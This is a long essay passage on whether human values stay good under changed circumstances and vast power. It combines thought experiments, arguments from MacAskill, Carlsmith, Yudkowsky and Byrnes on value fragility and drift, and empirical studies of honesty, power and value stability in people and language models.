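Suppose a boy grows up on a sugar plantation in Jamaica in the 1760s. His parents and his priest tell him that slavery is natural and proper, and he believes them. In his thirties he moves to London, where he reads the memoirs of a man who escaped slavery and gets to know others who did. By forty he has freed the people he inherited and is campaigning for abolition.

At twenty he would have called the man he became a traitor to his family. Whether his values were lost by his younger self's standards depends on why he had accepted slavery. If he thought it wrong to torment anyone who could suffer, but believed his father's assurance that the people in the cane fields were content, he might have changed his mind on learning the facts. His old concern would then have extended to more people. If he knew how they suffered and thought it didn't matter, he later acquired a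 new value, which his younger self had no reason to welcome.

At forty he thinks his values have improved. His opinion is weak evidence that they have, because people nearly always approve of the values they currently hold. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the same point about whole societies. The processes that produced modern Western values also produced the people who now judge those values better than older ones, so their approval is no surprise.

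Ideal reflection means thinking with all the relevant facts, without errors of reasoning, and for as long as one likes. The planter's son would probably still oppose slavery after such reflection, since so much of the case for it rested on falsehoods. But reflection has to start from somebody's values, so the man of twenty and the man of forty might reach different conclusions however long each reflected.

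The people he freed are glad that he changed, but his brother, who hoped to inherit them, is not. Enslaved people far outnumbered planters in Jamaica, so a simple count would favour the son, but the planters would have denied that enslaved people had any say. Consulting "the people affected" requires first deciding whose interests count, which is what the son changed his mind about.

Some of those affected can't give a verdict. Forethought notes that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't organize or strike as oppressed groups of humans have done. Developers might also design digital minds that never complain and that enjoy serving people, even if their servitude is wrong. Their approval would be poor evidence that they were treated rightly, as it would have been if a planter had bred slaves to enjoy slavery.

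Finally, if there is a moral truth and it condemns slavery, the son improved regardless of what anyone thinks of him. Nobody can look this truth up, so people have to estimate it by reflecting and by listening to those affected. Whether such a truth exists still matters, because if it does, all the other judges could be wrong at once.

### The neighbour stops caring

In the reverse case, the kind neighbour gains vast power and gradually loses interest in her town. People begin to seem slow to her, then trivial, and eventually she thinks of them as most of us think of ants. She has considered the matter carefully and believes she has outgrown a childish attachment.

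| Judge | The planter's son turns against slavery | The neighbour stops caring about people |
|---|---|---|
| The person before | Probably a loss | A loss |
| The person after | An improvement | An improvement |
| The person after ideal reflection | Probably an improvement | Depends on where reflection starts |
| The people affected | An improvement to those he freed, a loss to other slaveholders | A loss, unless she has altered them |
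| A moral truth | An improvement, if slavery is wrong | A loss, if other people matter |

The first two rows are nearly the same for the son and the neighbour, since each one's younger self would object and older self approves. Someone who wants to count the son as a success and the neighbour as a failure therefore can't rely on either self's judgment. Pope's observation that most people would refuse a pill that turned them into murderers has the same difficulty. If people could foresee and refuse such changes in their values, the neighbour's town would be safe, but the planter's son would have remained a slaveholder.

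Ideal reflection helps less with the neighbour than with the son, who held false beliefs that more information could correct. The neighbour may know everything about her townspeople, including how much they suffer, and not care. If she starts reflecting from her present values, she may find no mistake.

Her townspeople are better judges, but only by the standards they held before she gained power over their minds. If she first makes them adore her, they will approve of whatever she does next.

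### Three heights of the bar

The judges disagree more as the standard gets stricter. A low standard requires that nobody exterminates humanity. A higher one also requires that other people keep their freedom. The highest requires that the future comes close to the best possible.

A Jamaica that kept slavery forever would clear the first bar but fail the second. The planter's son would have been as horrified by extermination at twenty as he was at forty, so for the first bar it hardly matters at which age we ask him. It matters for the second, because his views on freedom changed between those ages. At the highest bar, even two abolitionists who had worked together all their lives might disagree, because one wants a world of pious farmers and the other a world of cities and theatres.

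Pope set the lowest bar when he claimed that the vast majority of people would not destroy the world, since by "destroy" he meant leaving no existing humans alive. Many of his critics set the highest bar. Yudkowsky, for example, is comparing the future with what it could have been when he argues that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. Both could be right about the same person, because a ruler might leave all eight billion people alive and still waste nearly all the value the future could have had.

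In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill quantifies this gap. He calls avoiding near-term catastrophe *Surviving*, and the quality of the future if we survive *Flourishing*. Let S be the probability of surviving, and F the value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future is S × F. Making survival certain would add (1 − S)F, and making the future after survival as good as possible would add S(1 − F).

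MacAskill illustrates this with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own views. Perfect survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Perfect flourishing would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival.

By the same arithmetic, Pope's figure is of little use to anyone who applies the highest bar. Suppose S is the 96.25 percent of people who would leave humanity alive even on his pessimistic estimate. His claim is equally compatible with these people creating futures worth 90 percent of the best or only 10 percent. The expected value of handing power to a randomly chosen person is about 87 percent in the first case and under 10 percent in the second.

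MacAskill's standard for survival is also stricter than Pope's. He counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe alongside extinction, so a tyrant who kept everyone alive but permanently powerless would meet Pope's standard but not MacAskill's.

The low value of F may seem odd, because most people would be delighted with a world like ours but without disease, poverty and war. MacAskill calls this a common-sense utopia, and thinks it may be only a very small improvement on the present compared with how much better the best achievable futures would be. Whether he is right depends on the moral view used to measure value. If value keeps rising in proportion to the number of happy lives, the best futures could be vastly better than common-sense utopia, but they could be only a little better if a decent life for everyone is most of what matters.

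The highest bar is also a poor test of whether human values generalize *well*, since almost everyone would fail it. Someone freed from slavery would find it strange to hear that the difference between her old life and her new one barely counts. MacAskill says that work on flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as work on survival, and admits that progress on flourishing may be much harder. He doesn't suggest that survival or freedom is unimportant.

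### Fragility between humans

People who use the highest bar usually worry about AI, often because they accept the value fragility thesis. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to humans.

As he reconstructs the argument, right and slightly wrong values diverge once an agent searches far beyond the familiar options. If some arrangement of the universe is the best possible by the wrong values, we should expect it to be about as good by the right ones as a random arrangement, which is to say worthless. The argument requires only an agent, not necessarily a machine, that optimizes extremely hard and someone else whose values are a little different.

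Human values differ considerably. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include endless repetition and people living inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such futures. If they would still be content after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are in effect *paperclippers*, like the imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

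He gives another example from moral philosophy. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would aim for a universe full of bliss and the second for an empty one. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness, and each might find the others' universes worthless. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city, then divide and run to opposite ends of the map. Which train you take matters only if you travel past the point where the lines divide.

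The argument also applies to one person at different times. Someone who reads a book or falls in love may never have exactly the same values again. If exactness is essential, she can't trust her future self with the universe any more than she can trust a stranger. She can trust only her present self, who will be gone by the time she has seized power. On this view, the planter's son should have feared the voyage to London as a threat to his life, because it could change his values.

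Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith argues that the assumptions behind the fear of AI lead in this direction unless something stops them, and he considers several things that might.

Humans are much more like each other than like AIs, since they share bodies, genes, a type of brain and much of their upbringing. But this justifies trusting humans over AIs only if humans are similar *enough*. Suppose, on an invented scale, that two people's values are typically 1 unit apart and an AI's values are 100 units from either. If hard optimization ruins everything for anyone whose values are more than 10 units from the ones being optimized, people can trust each other but not the AI. If the limit is 0.1, they can't trust each other either, and if it is 1,000, they can trust the AI as well. Someone who fears AIs but trusts humans therefore needs a reason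 to think the limit is between 1 and 100, and the fragility argument in its usual form doesn't specify a limit.

Alternatively, people who now disagree might agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". Anyone who holds it must also explain why reflection would bring humans to agreement but lead AIs to bad values. Yudkowsky argues that the danger arises because reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so a mind that is making its goals consistent can settle on any of countless consistent sets. Soares adds that the first AI minds will have many conflicting impulses, and that their final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Both descriptions also fit human minds quite well, so they don't readily explain why reflection would affect humans differently.

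The remaining possibility is to accept that the worry also applies to humans. Carlsmith thinks the problem then looks less like one about values and more like one about the balance of power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's strength mean they never have to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators. It is less surprising that we can't trust an AI to rule the universe unchecked if we wouldn't trust any human to do so.

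He warns against taking too much comfort from this. AI might destroy the existing balance, and a world of many competing AIs would not be good if all of them wanted worthless things. Those who care about others need enough power to protect what they care about, though not enough to rule everyone else.

A commenter on the essay argued that if adding powerful beings with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, since each new person has different values and reduces our share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. This is a good reply to anyone who fears different values as such, but it doesn't address the fear of beings with vast power, because a new baby joins the existing balance of power and can't overturn it.

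Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans would do far better than a paperclipper, both in leaving others alive and in making the future pleasant to live in. He therefore judges that human values do fairly well by the less demanding standards, but he doesn't claim that they would meet the most demanding one.

### Whether reflection gives one answer

Ideal reflection looked like the most promising standard because it seemed to let us approve of the planter's son and condemn the neighbour. It can do so reliably only if different people would reach much the same values by reflecting. Carlsmith sets aside the difficulties with ideal reflection in *An even deeper atheism*, but discusses them in a separate essay, *On the limits of idealized values*.

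The case for agreement starts with the values almost everyone already shares, such as health, wealth and freedom. Many moral disputes are also really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many such disputes, and could let each person simulate what they would conclude after thinking about a question for millions of years.

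Forethought is unpersuaded because health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so people with very different ultimate goals will want them. Once everyone has plenty, the goals themselves will matter more. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both support a hospital. But with enough power, the first might create an endless, uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would find empty.

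People also haven't done much moral reflection yet. If they started with similar values, their values would still be similar after a little reflection, so agreement now gives little reason to expect agreement after much more.

Some existing agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after pressure from the US government. Forethought gives the spread of abolition as another case, because Britain pushed many countries into ending slavery. The planter's son changed his mind after listening to people who had been enslaved. A government that ended slavery to placate the British navy also did the right thing, but its change of policy is weak evidence of where reflection leads.

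MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider what would follow if there is a moral truth and if there isn't. If there is, people who reflect well may be more likely to reach the same beliefs. But the truth might seem bizarre to them. They might avoid learning it if believing it would automatically motivate them to act against their own interests. If believing it wouldn't motivate them, they might learn it and carry on as before, as many people do after concluding that they ought to give more to charity.

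If there is no fact about which values are correct, each person's standard is presumably what she would want after reflecting in the way she prefers. People would then differ in the values they start with and in how they reflect. One might give great weight to her first intuitions, while another might drop any intuition that conflicted with a simple theory. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which of an immense range of possible experiences was best, and no fact would settle it.

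People might also ignore the result of their reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a man choosing a birthday present for his partner. He suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection he would see no reason to favour his partner over a stranger, but few people in his position would cancel the present. Yet a surprising number of readers of early drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

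Wei Dai's *Morality is Scary* takes this doubt further. Dai worries that alignment researchers, who suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out, mistake this habit for human nature. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he thinks most people instead use morality to win status in their group. Storr cites a study in which only 31 of 11,672 organ donations were anonymous. If Dai is right, giving everyone an AI adviser might just make them better at winning status by their own group's rules. Part of him fears many futures in which researchers have "solved" alignment more than one in which an AI wipes out all biological life.

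The organ figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because many donors give to relatives, who know who the donor is. One researcher also replied that moral philosophers seek status too, in a group that awards it for different things, and Dai agreed. The researcher thought that most people's real values are largely inborn and include some concern for others' happiness, and that moral talk mainly shapes what they pretend to value. If so, reflection would matter less than Dai supposes, because it would have less to change.

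The two also disagreed about how good an outcome must be for human values to count as generalizing well. The researcher suggested that, at the very least, an AI could give each person a private utopia, as isolated from other people's as that person wished. Dai objected that some people would fill theirs with simulated enemies to punish or inferiors to rule. The researcher granted that people might create such inferiors, but still much preferred this outcome to paperclips. Dai guessed it might be about halfway between paperclips and the best future on a logarithmic scale. If paperclips were worth 10⁻²⁰ of the best future, halfway would be 10⁻¹⁰. That is ten billion times better than paperclips, but someone who adds up happiness would see both as practically zero compared with the best future.

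People who disagree may still reach a good future if they can trade. In Forethought's example, most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants. Considerations like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of how much of its potential value the future would achieve, given survival, from under 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. He later settled on 5 to 10 percent. But the neighbour with vast power would not need to trade, and so would have no reason to leave any galaxies to others.

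### Value drift

*Value drift* is change in a person's or a society's values over time, whether or not the change is an improvement. The makers of a powerful AGI would have to decide how much value drift to allow, and in doing so they would in effect decide whether to judge the change by the earlier values or the later ones.

Byrnes describes a *value drift dilemma* in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If the makers of an AGI don't lock in some current values, such as the badness of torture, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out future moral growth and build a system that may break when the world no longer fits its concepts. Jamaican planters who could have locked in their values would have locked in slavery, but a society that locks in nothing has no protection against adopting a neighbour's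 worse values.

As with the dilemma about gut reactions, Byrnes mostly leans towards what humanity already does, which in this case is not locking values in. Nobody knows what the next generation will choose, but people are generally content to leave the future to it, although he has also remarked that they never had a choice.

In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith describes Lewis's fear that one generation will learn to shape human nature completely and so decide the values of everyone who comes after it. Lewis called that generation's rulers the *conditioners*. He compared parents who pass on a moral truth that also binds them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners, who believe in no such truth, to poultry-keepers who make the birds this way or that for their own purposes.

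Carlsmith thinks AI could put people alive today in roughly this position. Even if everyone on Earth had a vote, they would be a tiny minority of the people who might live under the result. He is also less sure than many in the field that there is no moral truth, and he wants future people to be able to notice it if there is one. But believing in a moral truth is not much of a safeguard, since the planter who taught his son that slavery was proper may well have believed he was passing one on.

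If nobody locks anything in, much depends on how values tend to change. Byrnes's optimist points out that normal people wouldn't force others into experience machines. His pessimist accepts this for the short term but thinks that in the long run human culture tends towards *reward hacking*, getting the brain's reward signal without the things the signal used to indicate. The optimist replies that uncoordinated human culture is more like a random walk.

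History would have trouble settling which of them is right about culture. Suppose values move each generation by a random step with standard deviation σ, plus a small constant push μ towards reward hacking. After *n* generations the push has moved them by nμ, while the random steps have typically moved them by σ√n. The push catches up when

n = (σ/μ)².

If μ is a tenth of σ, this takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Over written history, which spans about 200 generations, the push would be only about 1.4 times the typical random movement, so it would be hard to detect. After 10,000 generations it would be ten times the typical random movement and would account for most of the change.

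A pure random walk isn't reassuring either. Even without a push in any direction, values wander further from where they began over time, and an earlier generation would have no more reason to like a random destination than a hedonistic one. The optimist's better argument is again that a superintelligence could foresee changes in values and prevent them. But it would decide which changes to prevent by the values it already had, just as the planter, with that much foresight, would never have let his son go to London.

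## How robustness could be measured in people

Written history may be too short to show where values are drifting, but researchers have followed individuals for a decade or more. They have also studied how people behave when they are tempted with money, when nobody is watching, and when they control other people's earnings. Few of these researchers had AI in mind, and each method tests only part of the claim that human values generalize well.

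| Method | What changes | What researchers record | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel studies | Time and ordinary life events | What people say they value | Existence |
| Tests in many settings | The situation, at ordinary levels of power | Conduct, or people's reports of it | Frequency, but only for ordinary life |
| Altered incentives and observation | What people can gain and who will know | Usually a single choice | Frequency: whether decency needs an audience |
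| Assigned power | How many people someone controls, and with what options | Choices about other people's money | Frequency, on a very small scale |
| Separating two values | Whether two values favour the same option | Which value people follow | Comparison, if people and AIs take the same test |

### Stability over time

Most long-running studies of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite ones tend to conflict. Benevolence, which is concern for the people one deals with regularly, is next to universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Achievement and power are on the opposite side. Participants answer a questionnaire about how much each value matters to them and answer it again years later.

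A group's *rank order* on a value can stay stable while its *average level* changes, or the reverse. Suppose three people score 9, 7 and 5 for benevolence, and ten years later they score 6, 4 and 2. Their rank order is perfectly stable, with a correlation of 1, although all three care much less than they did. If they instead scored 5, 7 and 9, their average level would be unchanged, but the correlation would be −1. This matters for the debate about power because, if vast power made everyone more ruthless by the same amount, a study that reported only rank order would find perfect stability.

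Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. The rank-order correlation over the twelve years averaged 0.44 across values, with 0.45 for benevolence and a low of 0.38 for power. They also compared each person's ordering of the values in 2008 with that person's ordering in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61, but it was −0.97 for one participant, whose priorities had almost exactly reversed.

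Noise, such as hurried answers or a bad mood, probably explains part of why the twelve-year correlation is only 0.45. Even between 2008 and 2009, the correlation for benevolence was only 0.57, and people's concern for others is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. If nobody's benevolence really changed during that year, the true stability over twelve years is about 0.79 (0.45 divided by 0.57), and it is lower if some people's did. Researchers could measure the noise more directly by asking people again within minutes, as *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* does.

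The average importance of a value in a group can change even when people largely keep their rank order on it. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, while the average importance of power rose, as did that of benevolence and universalism taken together. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* found that among 465 high-school students, benevolence became less important relative to other values over three years, even though the students largely kept their rank order.

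Adults seem to change less, but still enough to matter. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found that value priorities were highly stable over three years in a national sample of 3,962 New Zealanders. But Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used German data covering a much longer period and concluded that values keep developing in adulthood, only more slowly. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out that few other studies have followed adults for so long.

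A value could be stable only because nothing has tested it, so studies of major life events are more relevant. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019) reviewed 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies of events such as war, emigration, having a child and starting university. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. The largest was 0.94 standard deviations, for the effect of war and terrorism on security, tradition and conformity, but this estimate comes from only three samples.

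There are two reasons not to rely heavily on these results. First, the estimates are positive for all four groups of values, including groups on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, which should not rise together, so it is safer to read them as the size of a change than as its direction. Second, the passage of time alone had about as large an effect as most of the events. For security, tradition and conformity, the effect of time was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for education and 0.22 for emigration. Pop and David also consider the studies too varied for a single overall figure.

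Panel studies give decent support to the existence claim, since many people keep caring about others through the changes of an ordinary life. They provide little evidence about how many would still do so with vast power, because no participant had it. They also usually rely on what people say about their values. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* is unusual in measuring behaviour as well, at four points in the early school years. The average score for concern for others rose from 0.42 to 0.58, but the score for supportive behaviour was 0.19 at the start and 0.12 at the end.

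### Consistency across situations

*Studies in Deceit* (1928), by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, is still the best-known attempt to measure honesty in many settings. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk. For example, children marked their own tests using an answer key, unaware that the researchers had a record of their original answers. In other tests, they could peek when their eyes were supposed to be shut, exaggerate their athletic scores, or pocket coins from a puzzle.

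Children who cheated on one classroom test were fairly likely to cheat on a similar one. But cheating in one kind of setting only weakly predicted stealing or lying in another, with correlations between different kinds of test averaging a little over 0.2. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that such weak correlations were typical of personality traits. Conduct in one situation seldom correlated above about 0.3 with conduct in a different one. Doris and Harman's argument against virtue grew out of this tradition.

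In a 2001 study, William Fleeson asked participants several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they were behaving, for example how talkative or careful they were being. Each person's answers varied a great deal from hour to hour, but their average in one week was close to their average in another.

Mischel and Fleeson can both be right. If single acts correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *k* acts correlate at about

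kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single acts correlate at *r* = 0.2, averages of ten acts correlate at 0.71 and averages of thirty at 0.88. We can therefore predict fairly well how honestly a child will behave on average from a few dozen incidents spread across her life, but not from just a few.

Whether the average matters most depends on the decision being made. It is the right measure for a colleague, because her good days make up for her bad ones. It is much less useful for someone with vast power, who might do irreversible harm on their worst day. Even a stable record of 98 honest acts in 100 includes two dishonest ones. An average also describes only the mix of situations in which it was measured. Fleeson's participants were living their normal lives, and their averages might have been quite different if they had faced a large temptation every hour.

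### Changed incentives and observation

If a shopkeeper might get caught cheating, her honesty reveals little about how much she hates cheating. Economists try to remove the risk of getting caught with the *dictator game*, in which one participant, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money, if any, to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say and usually never learns who the dictator was. Many dictators still give something, which looks like kindness towards someone who can't retaliate.

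The dictators may still care what the researchers think of them. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues removed this motive as well. Each dictator took an envelope to a private place, decided how much of $10 to leave for the stranger, and sealed it. A few envelopes had started with only blank paper, so nobody who opened an envelope without money could conclude that the dictator had kept it. About two-thirds of the dictators left nothing, far more than in versions where the experimenter could find out what each person gave.

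The remaining third are evidence that some people will give up a little money for a stranger when nobody is watching. The result weakens the frequency claim but doesn't settle it, because someone who keeps $10 from a researcher hasn't harmed anybody.

In 2007, John List varied what dictators could do rather than who could see them. In his standard version, about 70 percent gave the other person something. When they could also take up to $5 of the other person's money, only about 10 percent gave anything, although giving was just as easy as before. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar effect in 2008. He argued that dictators are partly trying to work out what the experiment is about, and when they can only give or not give, giving seems to be the point. This resembles the case of the woman and her friend, where nobody could tell what her visits expressed until the gratitude drug became an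 option.

People in a laboratory also know that somebody is studying them. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. Research assistants visited 355 cities in 40 countries and handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places. The assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried away. The wallets were transparent card cases, so the employee could see a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45. The researchers checked whether anyone wrote to the owner within 100 days.

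Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees there reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one. Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 Americans to predict the American results. These respondents expected money to reduce reporting, and their average guesses fell from 73 percent with no money to 55 percent with the larger sum. Academic economists predicted the results somewhat better, but they too expected a drop, though a slight one, with the larger sum.

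Fear of punishment does not explain this, because the effect of money was about the same whether or not there were security cameras or witnesses. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the money, so employees were not keeping the cash and returning the rest. Cohn and colleagues think there were two motives. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which is valuable only to the owner, so some seem to have cared about him. And in surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

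The wallet results suggest that a person's aversion to wrongdoing, *v* in the shopkeeper model, can rise with the possible gain *g*, sometimes faster than *g* does. A larger temptation may be easier to recognize as one, which fits the earlier observation that people resist heroin better than sweets.

The study doesn't show whether this holds for much larger sums, because $94 would not change many employees' lives. The setting may also have encouraged employees to return the wallets. Scientific American notes that the experiment doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find themselves. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, adds that each employee had just met someone who had apparently chosen not to keep the money, and may have followed his example.

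The figures also depend on how the researchers measured honesty. An employee who ignored an empty wallet may have been lazy rather than dishonest, and emailing the owner is only one way to look after lost property. Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023 and went back to recover the wallets. Many employees who never wrote to the owner had kept the wallet safe. Most owners would probably have been grateful to these employees, even though they failed by the email standard.

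### Changed power

A person in a dictator game has complete power over one stranger's payment. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied what happens when that power grows. They defined power as having both the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others, and varied it by changing how many people's pay a leader controlled and how many options the leader had.

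In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly chose 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision that affected people in the same room. By default, a leader received 220 points and a lone follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points while followers lost 180. The researchers called the last two choices antisocial because followers always lost more than the leader gained.

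With one follower and three options, the estimated probability of an antisocial choice was 0.39. It was 0.61 with three followers, 0.59 with a fourth option, and 0.78 with both. The researchers assigned power at random, so selfish people seeking out power can't explain these differences.

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 percent chose the antisocial option, and the researchers told participants this before the game. The leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. All began with one follower. Some kept that follower throughout, while others received two more followers in the second stage and the extra option in the third.

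The best evidence comes from leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option. Over the last two stages, 44 of the 94 leaders whose power stayed the same (47 percent) never chose it, compared with 13 of the 67 who gained power (19 percent). Leaders who had scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining power did not have a detectably smaller effect on them. Power had the largest effect on leaders with high testosterone.

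How bad this looks depends on the standard. A leader who chose the antisocial option once in ten decisions fails if the standard is never to choose it. If the standard is to choose it less than half the time, 80 percent of the leaders with unchanged power passed, compared with 48 percent of those who gained power. Power made a large difference under either standard. But more than half of the leaders with unchanged power also did something at least once that they had said a responsible leader would not do, so increased power can't fully explain the antisocial choices.

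The experiment also varied things other than power. To keep the ratio of gains to losses constant, the researchers spread the same total loss over more people. A leader with one follower could gain 50 points by taking 60 from that person, while a leader with three followers could gain the same amount by taking 20 from each. Some leaders may have chosen the antisocial option more readily because each victim lost less. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain. And since followers could not retaliate or identify the leader, leaders with little power were as safe from punishment as those with more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to larger temptations and more victims than about how they act when they no longer need other people's cooperation, which is what worries people about vast power.

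A larger possible gain made these leaders behave worse, while it made Cohn's employees behave better. This may be because the money in a wallet clearly belongs to someone else, so keeping it feels like theft. A leader in the game was choosing from payments that the researchers had offered her, and could tell herself that she was only playing. A researcher could test this explanation by running the leaders' game with money that the followers had earned or brought from home. If the explanation is right, it would offer little comfort, because a ruler with vast power could change the rules about what belongs to whom.

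### Separating values that usually coincide

Each of these experiments tries to separate two motives that normally lead to the same conduct, such as concern for others and concern for one's reputation. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a general method for testing language models.

The method has two phases. In the first, the model reads about an imaginary user's choices between AI assistants. The user always picks the option that combines a certain moral value with a certain trivial feature. For example, she might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model can't tell from these choices whether she cares about avoiding harm or about formal writing. In the second phase, the trivial features are swapped. In this example, the model has to predict whether she would choose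 an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally.

If v₁ and v₂ are the two moral values and s₁ and s₂ the two features, the user always chooses (v₁, s₁) over (v₂, s₂). The model must then predict the user's choice between (v₁, s₂) and (v₂, s₁). The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of tests in which the model predicts (v₁, s₂). It is 1 for a model that always follows the moral value, 0 for one that always follows the trivial feature, and about 0.5 for one that guesses.

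Across nine models, the rate was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Showing them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not describe current models.

Since the value and the feature fitted the user's choices equally well, predicting by the feature was not a mistake. The rate shows only which pattern a model picks up more readily when nothing in the examples favours either. It also describes the model's predictions about someone else, so a model could wrongly conclude that a user cares about formal writing and still avoid harming her.

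The result also doesn't show that people generalize better. Ashkinaze and colleagues used human participants only to check their materials. In one check, participants predicted a user's choice correctly 91 percent of the time, but they had been told which moral value she preferred, which the models had to work out. Nobody in the study took the same test as the models, so there is no human baseline. Giving people that test would be cheap, and it would be a direct, if narrow, way to check whether they generalize better than models.

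A version about people's own values would be harder to run, because a researcher can't give someone a new value in an afternoon. But she could create a situation in which acting fairly is also prudent, and then change it so that it no longer is. Suppose pairs of strangers play a game online every day for a month. One player in each pair, the divider, proposes how to split £10. If the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A divider who cares about her partner and one who only fears rejection will both make fair offers.

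After 20 days, the researcher takes away the partner's right to reject in half of the pairs and tells both players. A divider who shared only out of prudence should now keep nearly everything. In a third group of pairs, the partner never has the right to reject. These dividers are like the child emperor, while those whose partners lose the right are like the kind neighbour. If dividers whose partners lost the right share more in the last ten days than those whose partners never had it, learning among equals has had a lasting effect.

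People could be offering £5 just out of habit. To check, the researcher could end with an unfamiliar decision, such as how to divide a tedious chore, where concern for the partner would still guide people but a habit of offering £5 would not. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other treated their partners fairly at the end, the researcher would need about 95 pairs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also make sure they can't see individual choices, as Hoffman and colleagues did. Otherwise, participants would fear looking mean instead of fearing rejection.

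### From small power to vast power

Such a study could find no failures even if the true failure rate were fairly high. Suppose 30 people gain power and none of them abuses it. If the true failure rate is *q* and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − q)³⁰, which is 5 percent when *q* is about 0.095. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, we can't exclude a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

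In general, the highest rate that *n* clean cases leave open is the solution of

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It takes about 60 clean cases to show that fewer than 5 percent of people would fail, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than one in a thousand would. Pope's claim that over 95 percent of people would not destroy the world would therefore need at least 60 people to have had unlimited power and used it without doing so. There have been none.

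The cases also have to be independent. Thirty decent decisions by one leader are weaker evidence than one each by 30 leaders, because a single person made them all. Thirty students from one business school are better than one leader, but they are similar in age and education and may copy each other's ideas about what is fair.

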